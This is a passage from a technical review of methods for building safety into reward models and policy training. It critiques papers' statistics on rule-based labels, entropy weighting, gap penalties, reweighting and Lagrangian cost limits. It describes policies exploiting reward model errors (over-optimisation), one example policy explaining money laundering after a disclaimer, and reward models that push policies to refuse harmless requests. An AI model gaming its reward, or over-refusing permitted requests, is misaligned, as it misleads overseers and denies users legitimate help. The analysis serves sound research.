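The final model ranked 18 more pairs correctly than Skywork, gaining 26 where a refusal was the right answer and losing 8 where the request was harmless. Its lead over the alternatives may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers compared settings on the same benchmark. For example, they found that the score was about one point lower with three or ten rules than with five.

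Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 96.6% to 92.2%. Another version, trained once on 2,000 pairs instead of twice on 1,000, had the same safety score but a chat accuracy of only 81.6%. Safety plays little part in the chat comparisons, so the lower accuracy is a clear distortion that the safety score alone would not show.

The researchers relabelled part of Anthropic's public comparisons and trained one model on the new labels and another on the original human ones. With 5,000 pairs, the model trained on rule labels had a safety score of 93.7%, against 91.2% for the one trained on human labels. It was more accurate on "Do Not Answer" requests (90.1% against 72.8%) but less accurate on harmless ones (89.6% against 94.0%). This is the paper's cleanest experiment because only the labels differ. Li, Gao and colleagues take it as a sign that their labels could improve on human ones, but the results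 would look much the same if the rules simply favoured refusals. The experiment also does not test how well either model predicts new human judgements, so the effect on the fit to human preferences is unknown.

### ENCORE and the spread of a rule's grades

Averaging the selected rules gives each of them the same influence. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, instead weight rules by how widely their grades vary. They took ten rules from the same pool and had Llama3-70B grade both answers in about 70,000 human comparisons. For each rule, they calculated how often the answer that people preferred had the higher grade. They also calculated the entropy of the grades,

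H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of answers with a given grade. If 95% of answers get a 1 and the rest get a 0, the entropy is 0.20. If the grades are spread evenly over eleven values, it is 2.40, the highest possible for eleven values.

Rules whose grades had higher entropy were worse at predicting human preferences. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93 on the combined data, and −0.84 and −0.96 on its two component data sets. These correlations are strong, but they rest on only ten rules. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that evenly spread grades resemble random guessing. This is plausible if the grader scatters its grades when it is unclear how a rule applies. But a rule's grades could cover the whole range evenly and still be higher for the preferred answer every time, so a wide spread is not always a sign of noise. A rule that gave every answer the same grade would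 also have zero entropy and predict nothing.

The paper supports the finding with a theorem about weights trained on preferences. Let Δₖ be the preferred answer's grade on rule k minus the rejected answer's grade. The predicted score gap is G = Σ wₖΔₖ, and the Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is −log σ(G). The slope of this loss with respect to wₖ is

−σ(−G) × Δₖ.

If all the weights start at zero, G is zero and σ(−G) is one half for every pair, so the average slope is minus half the average of Δₖ. If preferred answers score 0.2 higher on a rule on average, the slope is −0.1 and training raises that rule's weight. If preferred and rejected answers score the same on average, the slope is zero and the weight doesn't change. As the other weights grow, σ(−G) starts to differ between pairs, but this slope stays near zero as long as those differences are unrelated to Δₖ.

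The theorem's derivation assumes only that such a rule fails to favour the preferred answers. It doesn't use entropy, although the theorem describes the rule as "maximally entropic". This failure can happen because the grader applies the rule badly or because the judges don't care about it, and the rule gets a near-zero weight in either case.

ENCORE does not train the weights. It sets them by the formula

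wₖ = e^(−Hₖ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(−Hⱼ/τ),

with τ = 2. A rule with an entropy of 0.20 gets three times the weight of one with 2.40. If the grader uses eleven values, no rule can have less than about 30% of the largest weight, so this penalty is much milder than the theorem would suggest. A smaller τ would make it harsher.

To test the formula, Li, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model with ten outputs, one for each rule, and combined the outputs in different ways. They also trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with a single output. All the models in this table started from Skywork.

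| Method | All safety pairs (%) | "Do Not Answer" requests (%) | Harmless requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | 82.7 | 80.8 | 60.0 |
| One random rule | 76.4 | 66.4 | 53.6 |
| Random weights | 84.2 | 81.6 | 65.3 |
| Equal weights | 85.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Weights from a trained network | 86.0 | 77.2 | 73.6 |
| ENCORE | 88.5 | 91.9 | 72.4 |

ENCORE ranked 22 more pairs correctly than equal weights did, and 17 of those pairs were "Do Not Answer" requests. With a different starting model, it scored 83.1%, compared with 77.7% for equal weights and 80.6% for random weights. The formula seems to help, at least on this benchmark.

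However, the table omits the starting model. Li, Gao and colleagues list two versions of Skywork at this size, with safety scores of 90.8% and 92.7% and at least 96% accuracy on harmless requests. ENCORE scored below both. The other starting model also scored lower after the training than the 86.6% it scored before. Learning to predict the safety grades apparently lowered scores, mostly on harmless requests, by more than the better weights raised them.

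### When judges ignore an important rule

The Bradley-Terry loss weights a rule by how well it predicts judges' choices, which may have little to do with how much harm a violation would cause. Suppose an answer gets a grade of 1 if it follows a rule and 0 if it breaks it. When one answer in a pair follows the rule, the other breaks it, and the remaining rules favour neither, the weight equals the score gap between them. If judges prefer the compliant answer in 80% of such pairs, the best weight is 1.39, as in the earlier two-answer example. At 50% it is zero. If the answers that break the rule tend to be more useful and judges choose the compliant one only 40% of the time, the weight is −0.41, and the reward model gives the policy a higher reward for breaking the rule.

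Mu and colleagues found that some annotators who ranked answers about self-harm favoured those with the number of a US suicide hotline, which is useless to people in other countries. OpenAI's example policy says that a soft refusal should preferably not list such resources. Weights fitted to those annotators' rankings could well have rewarded the hotline number.

A rule can also end up with little weight when judges respect it but violations are rare, as with a rule against a rare but catastrophic harm. Suppose judges prefer the compliant answer 80% of the time, and the loss includes a penalty of 0.01w² on the rule's weight w. If every pair contains one compliant answer and one violation, the best weight is 1.24. If only 1% of pairs do, it is 0.13, because the penalty stays the same while the evidence for the rule shrinks a hundredfold.

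OpenAI's method keeps a rule effective because the rankings come from the written policy. If judges like unsafe answers, the helpfulness model will score them highly, and fitting will then give the rules more weight. This protection is limited because the grades lie between 0 and 1. If the rules favour a refusal by at most 2.5 points and the helpfulness model scores a harmful answer 4 points higher, the harmful answer still gets the higher total score.

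A developer can also set the weights by hand. Mu and colleagues tried weights from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for a disallowed one, then multiplied them by ten. With the larger weights, 98.6% of a medium-sized policy's answers were free of unsafe content, and it answered 87.7% of harmless requests. With the fitted weights, the figures were 94.5% and 93.7%. Hand-set weights can thus put safety first, but in this test they also led the policy to refuse noticeably more harmless requests.

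The data-adaptive method doesn't use human judgments to make its labels, so human judges cannot overrule a rule, but other rules can. The pool contains a rule in favour of "creativity and original thought" as well as one against helping with human trafficking, and each selected rule counts equally. If answer B scores 1.0 higher than answer A on the trafficking rule, but A scores 0.3 higher on each of four minor rules, A wins by an average of 0.04 and becomes the preferred answer.

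ENCORE's weights do not depend on the judges' choices either, so a rule that judges ignore keeps its weight. But the formula ignores how serious a violation is, so an important rule that is hard to grade gets less weight than a trivial one that is easy to grade. Among the approaches in these papers, only weights trained on human preferences, as in ENCORE's theorem, allow the data to override a safety rule completely.

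Li, Chen and colleagues treat the near-zero weight as a reason to penalise high-entropy rules. That makes sense for a rule about clarity or tone, whose purpose is to predict what people like. For a safety requirement, a near-zero weight is better read as a sign that the comparisons do not reflect it. The developer can hold that rule's weight at or above a stated minimum and fit the others to the data. Any resulting rise in held-out loss would show how far the requirement departs from the judges' preferences.

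## Experiments on reward models: penalties that carry other prior knowledge

Safety labels and written rules encode what a developer wants, and judges may disagree with them. Other penalties encode beliefs about judges' preferences or about the model, for example that two nearly identical answers deserve nearly identical scores. If such a belief is true, adding the penalty should preserve or even improve the fit to new comparisons. Experiments with these penalties show how much a penalty harms the fit when developers don't intend it to overrule the judges.

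### A cap on the gap between similar answers

The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's, even when the two answers hardly differ. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models*, add a term that discourages large gaps:

loss = −log σ(d) − log σ(M − d).

Here d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, and M is a maximum gap that depends on how similar the two answers are. The added term is close to zero while d is far below M, and rises almost linearly once d exceeds M. The term therefore behaves like a rectified penalty with a rounded corner and a weight of one.

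The slope of the loss with respect to d is

σ(d − M) − σ(−d),

which is zero when d − M = −d, or d = M/2. Below that point training widens the gap, as the ordinary loss would, and above it training narrows the gap. Although M is supposed to be a maximum, the loss actually pulls the gap towards half of M.

One way to measure similarity is the length ratio, the shorter answer's length divided by the longer one's. With the published settings,

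M = 10 / (length ratio + 0.001) − 5.

When judges always prefer the same answer, the predicted preference depends on the answers' relative lengths. If they are equally long, M is about 5, so the gap settles at about 2.5 and the predicted preference is 92%. If one is half as long as the other, M is about 15, so the gap settles at about 7.5 and the predicted preference is nearly 100%. When judges prefer the same answer only 80% of the time, an M of 5 lowers the best gap from 1.386 to 1.27 and the predicted preference from 80% to 78%, so the cap has little effect when judges disagree.

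Length is a crude guide, since two answers of equal length can differ completely in quality. Zhou and colleagues also tried the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the answers from the language model BERT. This measure reflects meaning better, but it could still mislead on safety, because two medical answers that differ only in the dose are very similar texts even if one dose is lethal.

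### Whether the gains exceed chance

Zhou and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 dialogue comparisons and about 93,000 summary comparisons. They included two controls, one with a random cap M for each pair and one with the same M for every pair. If the controls had done as well as the similarity-based caps, any benefit would have come from limiting the gaps, not from the knowledge about similarity.

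| Cap on the gap | Dialogue accuracy (%) | Summary accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.93 | 72.20 |
| Random | 54.13 | 71.70 |
| Same for every pair | 54.40 | 71.70 |
| Based on length ratio | 55.87 | 72.50 |
| Based on cosine similarity | 56.53 | 72.60 |

The order is what one would expect if the knowledge about similarity helped, but the differences are tiny. All five dialogue figures correspond to whole numbers of correct rankings out of 750, which suggests a test set of that size. Each figure then has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, which is larger than the 1.6-point gain from the best cap. Comparing the models directly is more precise, because they ranked the same pairs. The best model got 12 more pairs right than the uncapped one, which would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 38 of the 750 pairs. Two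 models that are each right only slightly more than half the time probably disagree more often than that. The summary test set has about 5,000 pairs, but the gain there is only 0.4 points, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

The 56.53% is also the highest of ten results, each from a different setting of the cosine cap. Their average is 54.74%, slightly below the accuracy of the model with no cap. Two of the settings allow fairly similar gaps (M is 1.5 and 2.0 at a similarity of 0.95), but their accuracies are 52.26% and 55.20%. That difference is larger than the reported gain, and much of it may well be due to chance. The length-ratio cap improved accuracy more consistently, at nine of ten settings, but by less than a percentage point each time.

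It is also unclear how the cap could have changed the dialogue model much. The plotted gaps between dialogue answers reach only about 0.4, far below the 2.5 at which the slope reverses. At a gap of 0.4 and an M of 5, the ordinary loss pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.40, and the cap pushes them back together with a strength of 0.01. Gaps on the training pairs may have been larger, but these results mainly suggest that a loose cap does not visibly reduce accuracy.

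The policies trained on these reward models differed much more. On summaries, GPT-4 preferred the policy's output to a reference 70.5% of the time without a cap, 72.5% with the cosine cap, 52.2% with the same cap for every pair and 50.5% with random caps. The reward models behind these policies differed by less than a point in accuracy. Either an uninformative cap distorts the size of the reward gaps, which affects policy training but not accuracy, or the two control runs failed for some other reason. One run of each kind isn't enough to tell which, but the result suggests that a penalty shouldn't be approved just because accuracy has hardly changed.

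### Equal scores for reworded answers

A narrower belief about similarity is that rewording an answer should not change its score. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, had a language model paraphrase every answer in their training data, then minimised

(r(answer) − s)² + α × (r(answer) − r(paraphrase))².

They trained on numerical ratings instead of comparisons, so the first term is the squared distance from the human rating s, not the Bradley-Terry loss. The weight α was 10.

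If training could set each score independently, this penalty would leave the fit to the ratings unchanged at any weight, because each paraphrase could simply take the score of its original. In a model with shared parameters, the penalty acts on whatever the model uses to compute the scores. Suppose the score is w × f, where f is a single feature of the text, and paraphrasing changes f by a random amount e. The best w is then

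w = average(f × s) / (average(f²) + α × average(e²)).

If f² averages 1 and e² averages 0.1, a penalty weight of 10 doubles the denominator and halves w. A feature that paraphrasing doesn't change keeps its full influence. The penalty is a form of ridge regularisation that shrinks the coefficients of wording features most. It improves predictions on new text if those features predicted ratings only by accident, and worsens them if raters cared about the wording.

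Wu and colleagues tested the resulting model on RewardBench and on versions of its pairs altered in 28 ways. The alterations included typing errors, stray quotation marks, paraphrases and jailbreak templates, and were designed to keep the better answer better. As a control, they trained another model on the same paraphrases as ordinary extra data, giving each paraphrase the rating of its original.

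| Category | Original pairs: standard / extra data / penalty (%) | Altered pairs: standard / extra data / penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 / 93.0 / 90.5 | 78.3 / 80.8 / 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 / 67.5 / 66.4 | 54.1 / 54.6 / 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 / 79.8 / 78.9 | 75.3 / 72.6 / 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 / 85.2 / 84.9 | 65.9 / 67.0 / 69.1 |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original pairs in every category and raised it on the altered pairs in every category except safety. Wu and colleagues regard accuracy on the altered pairs as the better guide to quality, because a model can do well on the originals by exploiting quirks of the benchmark. In the mathematics pairs, for example, the result is always in a box in the correct answer and under a heading in the wrong one. When they swapped the two formats, the accuracy of one leading reward model fell from over 95% to 73%. A penalty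 that stops a model from relying on such quirks will lower its score on the original pairs without making it worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

That defence doesn't cover the safety pairs, where the penalised model did worse on both versions. The gap between its two accuracies shrank from 9.2 points to 5.8, but only because accuracy on the originals fell further than accuracy on the other versions. Wu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training data contained no explicit safety examples. They concede that it contained no explicit coding or arithmetic examples either, and that the improvement there could not have been expected beforehand. A developer who adds a penalty for general robustness should therefore check safety separately.

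The researchers also varied the penalty weight α and found that, for one alteration, accuracy fell less at higher weights. A smaller drop is a poor basis for choosing the weight, because a model that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly consistent but useless. The main results do not include the error on held-out human ratings, so they don't show how much the penalty distorted the model's fit to the kind of data it was trained on.

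Wu and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers, or to select answers for further training. A language model judged the results from the penalised version better in up to 59% of cases. The same language model had written the paraphrases used to train the penalised version, so its judgements may have been biased towards that version.

### Keeping the model's language ability

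A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next word with a new part that outputs a score, and begin training it from random values. Early in training, this random part can send misleading signals back into the network and damage what it learned from large amounts of text. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, therefore keep the word-prediction part as well. Both parts read the same hidden states, the network's internal representation of the text, and training minimises

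(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss.

The text loss falls as the network gives more probability to the answers that judges preferred, so the hidden states have to remain useful for writing. *Would I Lie To You?* builds in a similar prior belief by penalizing distance from the original parameters, but the text loss lets the parameters move as long as the network keeps its language ability.

Yang and colleagues motivate the penalty by imagining a policy that tries to exploit the reward model, which is trained to keep that policy's reward low. Solving for the best such policy gives a loss that contains a text-generation term. The exact calculation is impractical, so they replace this policy with the separate word-prediction part. Because of this substitution, the derivation is a reason to try this form of penalty but does not guarantee that it works.

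The experiments compared the penalised model with an ordinary reward model and a "frozen" one, in which training could change only the scoring part. All three started from Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. The test pairs were 8,000 held-out comparisons from the training source and pairs from two other sources: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which records human preferences between chatbot answers.

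| Training pairs | Model | Same source (%) | HHH-Alignment (%) | MT-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Penalised | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Penalised | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
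| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | Penalised | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |

The penalty improved accuracy in all nine comparisons with the ordinary model, including those on pairs from the training source. On those pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the gains of 2.7 and 2.9 points with the smaller data sets are well beyond sampling error, while the gain of 1.1 points with 400,000 pairs is less certain. The penalty helped more on these pairs when there was less training data, as a useful prior should. With 8,000 training pairs, the ordinary model did worse on HHH-Alignment than the frozen one, which supports the idea that training had damaged its existing representations.

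Yang and colleagues also tested other additions to the loss. A margin on the score gap and label smoothing, which treats each verdict as slightly uncertain, gave no consistent improvement. Neither did a term, −log σ(r), that rewards high scores for preferred answers. It has the same form as a safety label that marks every preferred answer as safe. These results make it less likely that any penalty would have helped. Replacing the preferred answers in the text loss with general text from books and web pages worked almost as well with 400,000 training pairs. With 40,000 pairs, it was less effective on HHH-Alignment (74.5%) but still better than the ordinary model. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from preserving the network's language ability rather than from training on the preferred answers again.

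The weight matters, however. The researchers used an α of 0.01 and found that both 0 and 0.1 gave worse results on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. When they used a simpler scoring part, 0.001 worked better. A weight of 0.01 sounds negligible, but its effect depends on the scale of the text loss, which is

−log σ(0.1 × log P(answer)).

For an answer whose log-probability is −100, the text loss is about 10. The penalty then adds 0.1 to the total loss, while the preference loss of an untrained model is about 0.69. If the text loss were −log P(answer), it would be 100, so the weight would have to be ten times smaller for the same effect. The experimental results are consistent with this. With the simpler text loss and 40,000 training pairs, a weight of 0.001 gave 80.7% on HHH-Alignment, close to the 78.7% of the original version, while a weight of 0.005 gave only 72.4%. It is therefore unsafe to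 copy a weight from one paper to another unless the loss is exactly the same.

The penalty raised accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs in three of four cases. With 40,000 training pairs, the Gemma model improved from 59.9% to 69.5%, and Mistral 7B, a larger model, improved from 74.7% to 83.6%. With 400,000 pairs, Gemma improved from 73.8% to 77.9%, but Mistral slipped from 86.7% to 85.8%. The penalty contains no information about safety. It probably helps a model trained on few comparisons use what it already knows about harm, and helps less when there are many.

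The penalty also made the reward models harder to exploit. In one test, Yang and colleagues used a strong reward model as the true standard to label 20,000 pairs, then trained new reward models on those labels with and without the penalty. They used each new model to pick the best answer from a growing number of candidates, up to 405. With the 7B models, the true score of the chosen answers reached about 1.5 with the penalty and about 0.5 without it, although the ordinary model's own scores kept rising.

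### Reasons for a preference, and smooth rewards

Judges can also say why they preferred something. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected such reasons for a simulated robot that drives off-road to a goal. In 350 comparisons, a person watched two clips, chose one, and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model had to predict both the choice and the reasons:

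loss = preference loss + 0.2 × reason loss + 0.001 × regularisation.

The regularisation term is the average squared reward per step plus the average squared change in reward from one step to the next. Judges see whole clips, so their comparisons provide information only about the difference between two clips' total rewards. A total of 1 over two steps could be 1 and 0, or 0.5 twice. Penalising changes favours the even split and can do so without changing the total, so it helps choose between rewards that the comparisons can't distinguish. Penalising the size of the rewards also shrinks the gaps between clips' totals, as a squared-score penalty does. Smoothness is a sensible assumption for most driving, but a doubtful one for collisions, where the danger is concentrated in a moment.

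The researchers trained policies on the task's own reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward. They counted a run as a success if the robot reached the goal without a collision, and measured clearance as the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle.

| Terms in the reward model's loss | Success, multiplier 0.1 (%) | Clearance, multiplier 0.1 | Success, multiplier 0.2 (%) | Clearance, multiplier 0.2 |
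|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7 ± 4.7 | 1.82 | 65.0 ± 2.4 | 1.78 |
| With reasons | 73.3 ± 0.0 | 1.90 | 68.3 ± 2.4 | 2.01 |
| With regularisation | 75.0 ± 2.4 | 1.80 | 81.7 ± 7.1 | 2.05 |
| With both | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 1.99 | 73.3 ± 4.7 | 2.18 |

Regularisation alone gave the highest success rate, 81.7%, while the full loss gave the largest clearance and a success rate of 73.3%. This is weak evidence for the trade-off between safety and task completion that Nayak and colleagues describe. The means and standard deviations are consistent with two sets of 30 runs for each policy, so the success rates would be 49 and 44 out of 60, a difference that could easily be chance. With the smaller multiplier, the full loss was best on both measures. Success also requires avoiding collisions, so the success rate is partly a measure of safety.

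The benefit of regularisation over preferences alone is more convincing. With the larger multiplier, regularisation produced 49 successes against 39, a difference of about two standard errors if the runs are independent. In a blind comparison, three annotators favoured the policy from the regularised model 81.8% of the time, and the one from preferences alone 23.1% of the time. Without any added term, the learned reward did not improve on the task's own reward, which had produced a success rate of 67.5% in a separate comparison. The data set seems to have been too small to determine the reward well, so even a general belief about its shape was useful. The effect on fit is harder to judge, because only 35 comparisons were held out for validation and each one changes accuracy by almost three points.

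### Reweighting the training pairs

A developer can change how much each training pair counts instead of adding a penalty to the loss. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) did this in *Patterning in Practice* to counter reward models' well-known bias toward long, heavily formatted answers. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, which presents each correct and wrong answer in three styles, from short to long and formatted. In the "Easy" pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the "Hard" pairs the wrong one does, and in the "Normal" pairs the styles match.

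The method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, here from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 comparisons.
2. Sample many slightly different versions of its parameters that still fit the training data well.
3. For each training pair, calculate across these versions how its loss varies with the loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. If a training pair's loss tends to be low when the Hard loss is low, giving that pair more weight should reduce the Hard loss. The paper calls this predicted response the pair's susceptibility.
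4. Choose a target, such as a higher Easy loss and a lower Hard loss. Calculate the smallest change in the weights that should produce it, then retrain with those weights.

Retraining minimises the weighted average loss, Σ ρ × loss / Σ ρ, where ρ is each pair's weight. A developer still has to choose an overall weight that sets the method's strength. The researchers chose this weight and the target by trying several combinations.

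Across five training runs, accuracy on the Hard pairs rose by 14.2 points (standard error 1.2), from 42.4% to 56.6%. Accuracy on the Easy pairs fell by 14.0 points, from 87.6% to 73.6%, and the overall average barely changed. Some loss on the Easy pairs is expected because style no longer helps the model. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, used as an outside check, fell by 1.4 points, though the researchers had consulted that benchmark when choosing the target.

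Accuracy fell sharply in one category, which is not visible in the average. RM-Bench includes harmless requests where the correct answer complies and the wrong one refuses. On the Easy pairs in this category, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Refusals are usually short, so a model that has learned to score long answers lower may also learn to favour refusals. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs, 2,112 in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this with an ablation. Such problems are easier to trace with reweighting than with a penalty, because each weight belongs to a particular pair that someone can read.

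A finer target, with a separate goal for each category and difficulty, reduced the accuracy loss on the Easy pairs to 5.6 points and still raised accuracy on the Hard pairs by 10.2 points. But it lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, which was not the benchmark used to define the target.

Reweighting can distort the model's fit to the preference data even though, unlike a penalty, it adds no outside term to the loss. The calculation gave a negative weight to 5.3% of the pairs, or roughly 3,900. The researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in these pairs, which trains the model to contradict the judges directly. Even positive weights change which comparisons influence the model most when it cannot fit them all.

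Giving every comparison of a pair the same positive weight affects predictions only because the network shares parameters across pairs. If training could set each answer's score independently, doubling the weight of every comparison between answers A and B would leave the best-fitting gap between their scores unchanged. A penalty on scores can change a particular answer's score even without shared parameters, and it can apply to answers that appear in no comparison. When a data set contains almost no examples of some severe harm, reweighting can make the few relevant pairs count for more, but if there are none, the developer has to add new data or put the requirement into the loss.

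## Experiments on trained policies: fixed, adaptive and rectified safety weights

A reward model can predict held-out comparisons accurately and still give very high scores to a few bad answers. These errors barely lower accuracy if they are rare in the data, but policy training favours whatever scores highest, so the policy tends to learn to give these bad answers. Experiments on trained policies are therefore a harder test of a safety weight than experiments on reward models alone.

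### Why policy training exposes errors in the scores

Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase for which the reward model wrongly adds 1 to the answer's score. Misranking every such answer would lower the model's accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point. But the best policy multiplies the odds of these answers by e^(1/β), where β is the coefficient on the penalty for departing from the starting policy. If β is 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, and the share of such answers rises from 0.1% to about 96%.

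This is called over-optimisation. As Lambert describes it, the policy gets better at raising the reward model's score, but the score no longer tracks what users want. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) also notes that policies often exploit shortcuts in reward models.

Asking people to rate every policy at every stage of training would be expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model. As in the later test by Yang and colleagues, a second reward model learns from the gold model's labels. The policy trains against this second model, and researchers can see where the two models' scores diverge. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the 2022 study found that overoptimization persisted, although larger reward models and more training data reduced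 it. The set-up can't capture errors in the gold labels themselves, such as a judge choosing an answer that only appears to do what was intended.

Cost models have the same weakness. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a user asks how to launder money through a business. A policy trained with the method of Dai and colleagues replies that this is highly illegal and not recommended, then explains how to do it. A cost model that lowers its cost estimate too much because of the disclaimer would encourage such answers.

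### Seven fixed weights and one multiplier

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, the border between safe and unsafe. This is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third. Even the stricter limit allows 20% of answers to have a cost of +5 if the rest have a cost of −5.

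They let a Lagrange multiplier set the weight on the cost and compared the result with fixed weights, using the reward

helpfulness score − ν × cost,

with ν at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared the answers of each trained policy with those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The two lowest weights improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but the improvements were still smaller than with the multiplier. The multiplier fell once the policy met the limit, so training did not keep pushing costs down.

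The results at the extremes are unsurprising. The comparison with weights of 1 and 2 is more informative, but it doesn't show that the weight has to change during training. The grid is coarse, and a fixed weight of 1.5 or 3 might have done as well. The natural control would be to retrain with the weight fixed at the multiplier's final value. If this run matched the adaptive one, that would suggest the multiplier helps by finding a good weight, whereas a worse result would suggest that the changes during training matter too.

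The scaling of the objective may also have affected the comparison. Dai and colleagues divide the adaptive objective by 1 + λ, where λ is the multiplier, but keep the coefficient on the departure penalty at 0.05. The weight on the cost is then λ / (1 + λ), which never exceeds 1, so it is at most 20 times the weight on departure from the starting policy. If the fixed-weight runs used the formula above without this scaling and with the full coefficient of 0.1, the ratio at ν = 100 would be 1,000. Some of the damage at high weights could then come from the policy drifting too far. This would not explain the result at ν = 1, where the two objectives differ only by a factor of two overall.

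The choice of judge adds some uncertainty. Dai and colleagues separately compared the policies from the three rounds, with both GPT-4 and people as judges, and converted the results into Elo ratings. From Alpaca-7B to the final policy, helpfulness rose by 245 points according to GPT-4 and 364 according to people, which correspond to expected win rates of 80% and 89%. Harmlessness rose by 268 points according to GPT-4 and 238 according to people, which correspond to 82% and 80%. GPT-4 can detect large improvements, but these results don't establish that it can rank policies trained with similar safety weights.

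### The fall in harmful answers over three rounds

Crowdworkers also labelled the policies' answers as safe or harmful. The share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% after the third round, but many things changed over the three rounds. Every round used new preference data and new reward and cost models. From the second round, the researchers attacked the latest policy themselves and added the prompts that succeeded. They also tightened the cost limit, quadrupled the multiplier's step size and reduced the weight of a term that keeps the policy close to its earlier supervised training.

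No fixed-weight policy went through the same three rounds, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall is due to the multiplier. The evaluation set included a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks. These are a fair test of unseen prompts if the researchers kept them out of training, but they come from the same people as the training attacks and resemble them.

Dai and colleagues also tested two changes to what the policy trains on. When they replaced the separate judgements with one overall preference, helpfulness still improved notably but harmlessness improved much less. Replacing the cost model with a plain safety classifier's output also made training much less effective at reducing harm. This second result raises doubts about Pandit and colleagues' method, which relies on a classifier trained only on safety labels.

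### Capping a reward where it stops being reliable

A limit on cost doesn't stop the policy from over-optimising the helpfulness score. To prevent this, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023 to raise each reward only up to its "proxy point", where it stops agreeing with an outside measure of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implements the method with a single learned reward model instead of the original's several rule-based rewards.

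The re-implementation works as follows:

1. Train policies to maximise the reward model's score, with no penalty for departing from the starting policy.
2. Plot the score of a gold model against the reward model's score, and find where the gold score stops rising.
3. Train a new policy to stay as close as possible to the starting policy while reaching that score, with a Lagrange multiplier to set the weight on the reward.

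Suppose the gold score rises until the reward model's score reaches 6, then falls. The target is 6, and a policy that reaches it has no incentive to score higher.

With one reward model, choosing a cap is another way to choose β, because the policy closest to the start that reaches a given average score has the same form as the ordinary RLHF policy, in which an answer's probability is multiplied by e^(r/β). With several rewards, each has its own multiplier, and the caps also determine how the rewards are weighed against one another. However, a cap found by maximising one reward alone may be wrong when the policy is raising several at once.

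The method also needs a reliable judge to locate the point. In a simulation, a gold model can be the judge, but a developer would have to collect human ratings along the way, and probably collect them again whenever she retrained the reward model.

Cost limits already provide this kind of cap on the safety side. Once the policy meets the limit, a multiplier falls and a rectified penalty disappears, which reduces the pressure to find answers that the cost model wrongly scores as extremely safe. A plain fixed weight keeps applying that pressure even after the policy meets the limit.

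### A rectified penalty in practice

Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model in Dai and colleagues' method with their labels-only model, and the multiplier with a fixed weight on a rectified penalty. The labels-only model outputs the probability that an answer is unsafe, so costs lie between 0 and 1.

#### The cost model on shared data

In an earlier comparison, Pandit and colleagues' newer cost model may have done better than Dai and colleagues' older one only because of its training data. Pandit and colleagues also trained their model on Dai and colleagues' data and tested both models on the same 1,000 answers. The newer model correctly classified 444 of the 466 safe answers and 526 of the 534 unsafe ones. The older model correctly classified all 534 unsafe answers but only 44 of the 466 safe ones.

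This removes the difference in data but not in starting models. It also implies that the older model was 57.8% accurate, whereas Dai and colleagues reported 85.83% for their unified cost model on their own test data. The older model's errors here are all in the same direction, which again suggests a misplaced zero point. If the same problem affected policy training, the older cost model was at a disadvantage that recalibration might have removed.

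#### What the guarantee covers at the chosen settings

The experiments used a weight of 20. If rewards go up to 10, Pandit and colleagues' theorem allows the average cost to exceed its limit by 10 / 20, or 0.5.

The paper lists the limit as −0.4 and −0.5. If the limits were really negative, the penalty would always apply, because a probability is never negative, and the method would amount to an ordinary fixed weight. The values probably follow Dai and colleagues' notation, in which the listed number is added to the cost, which would make the real limits 0.4 and 0.5. With a limit of 0.5, the theorem guarantees only that the average cost is at most 1, which is true of every policy.

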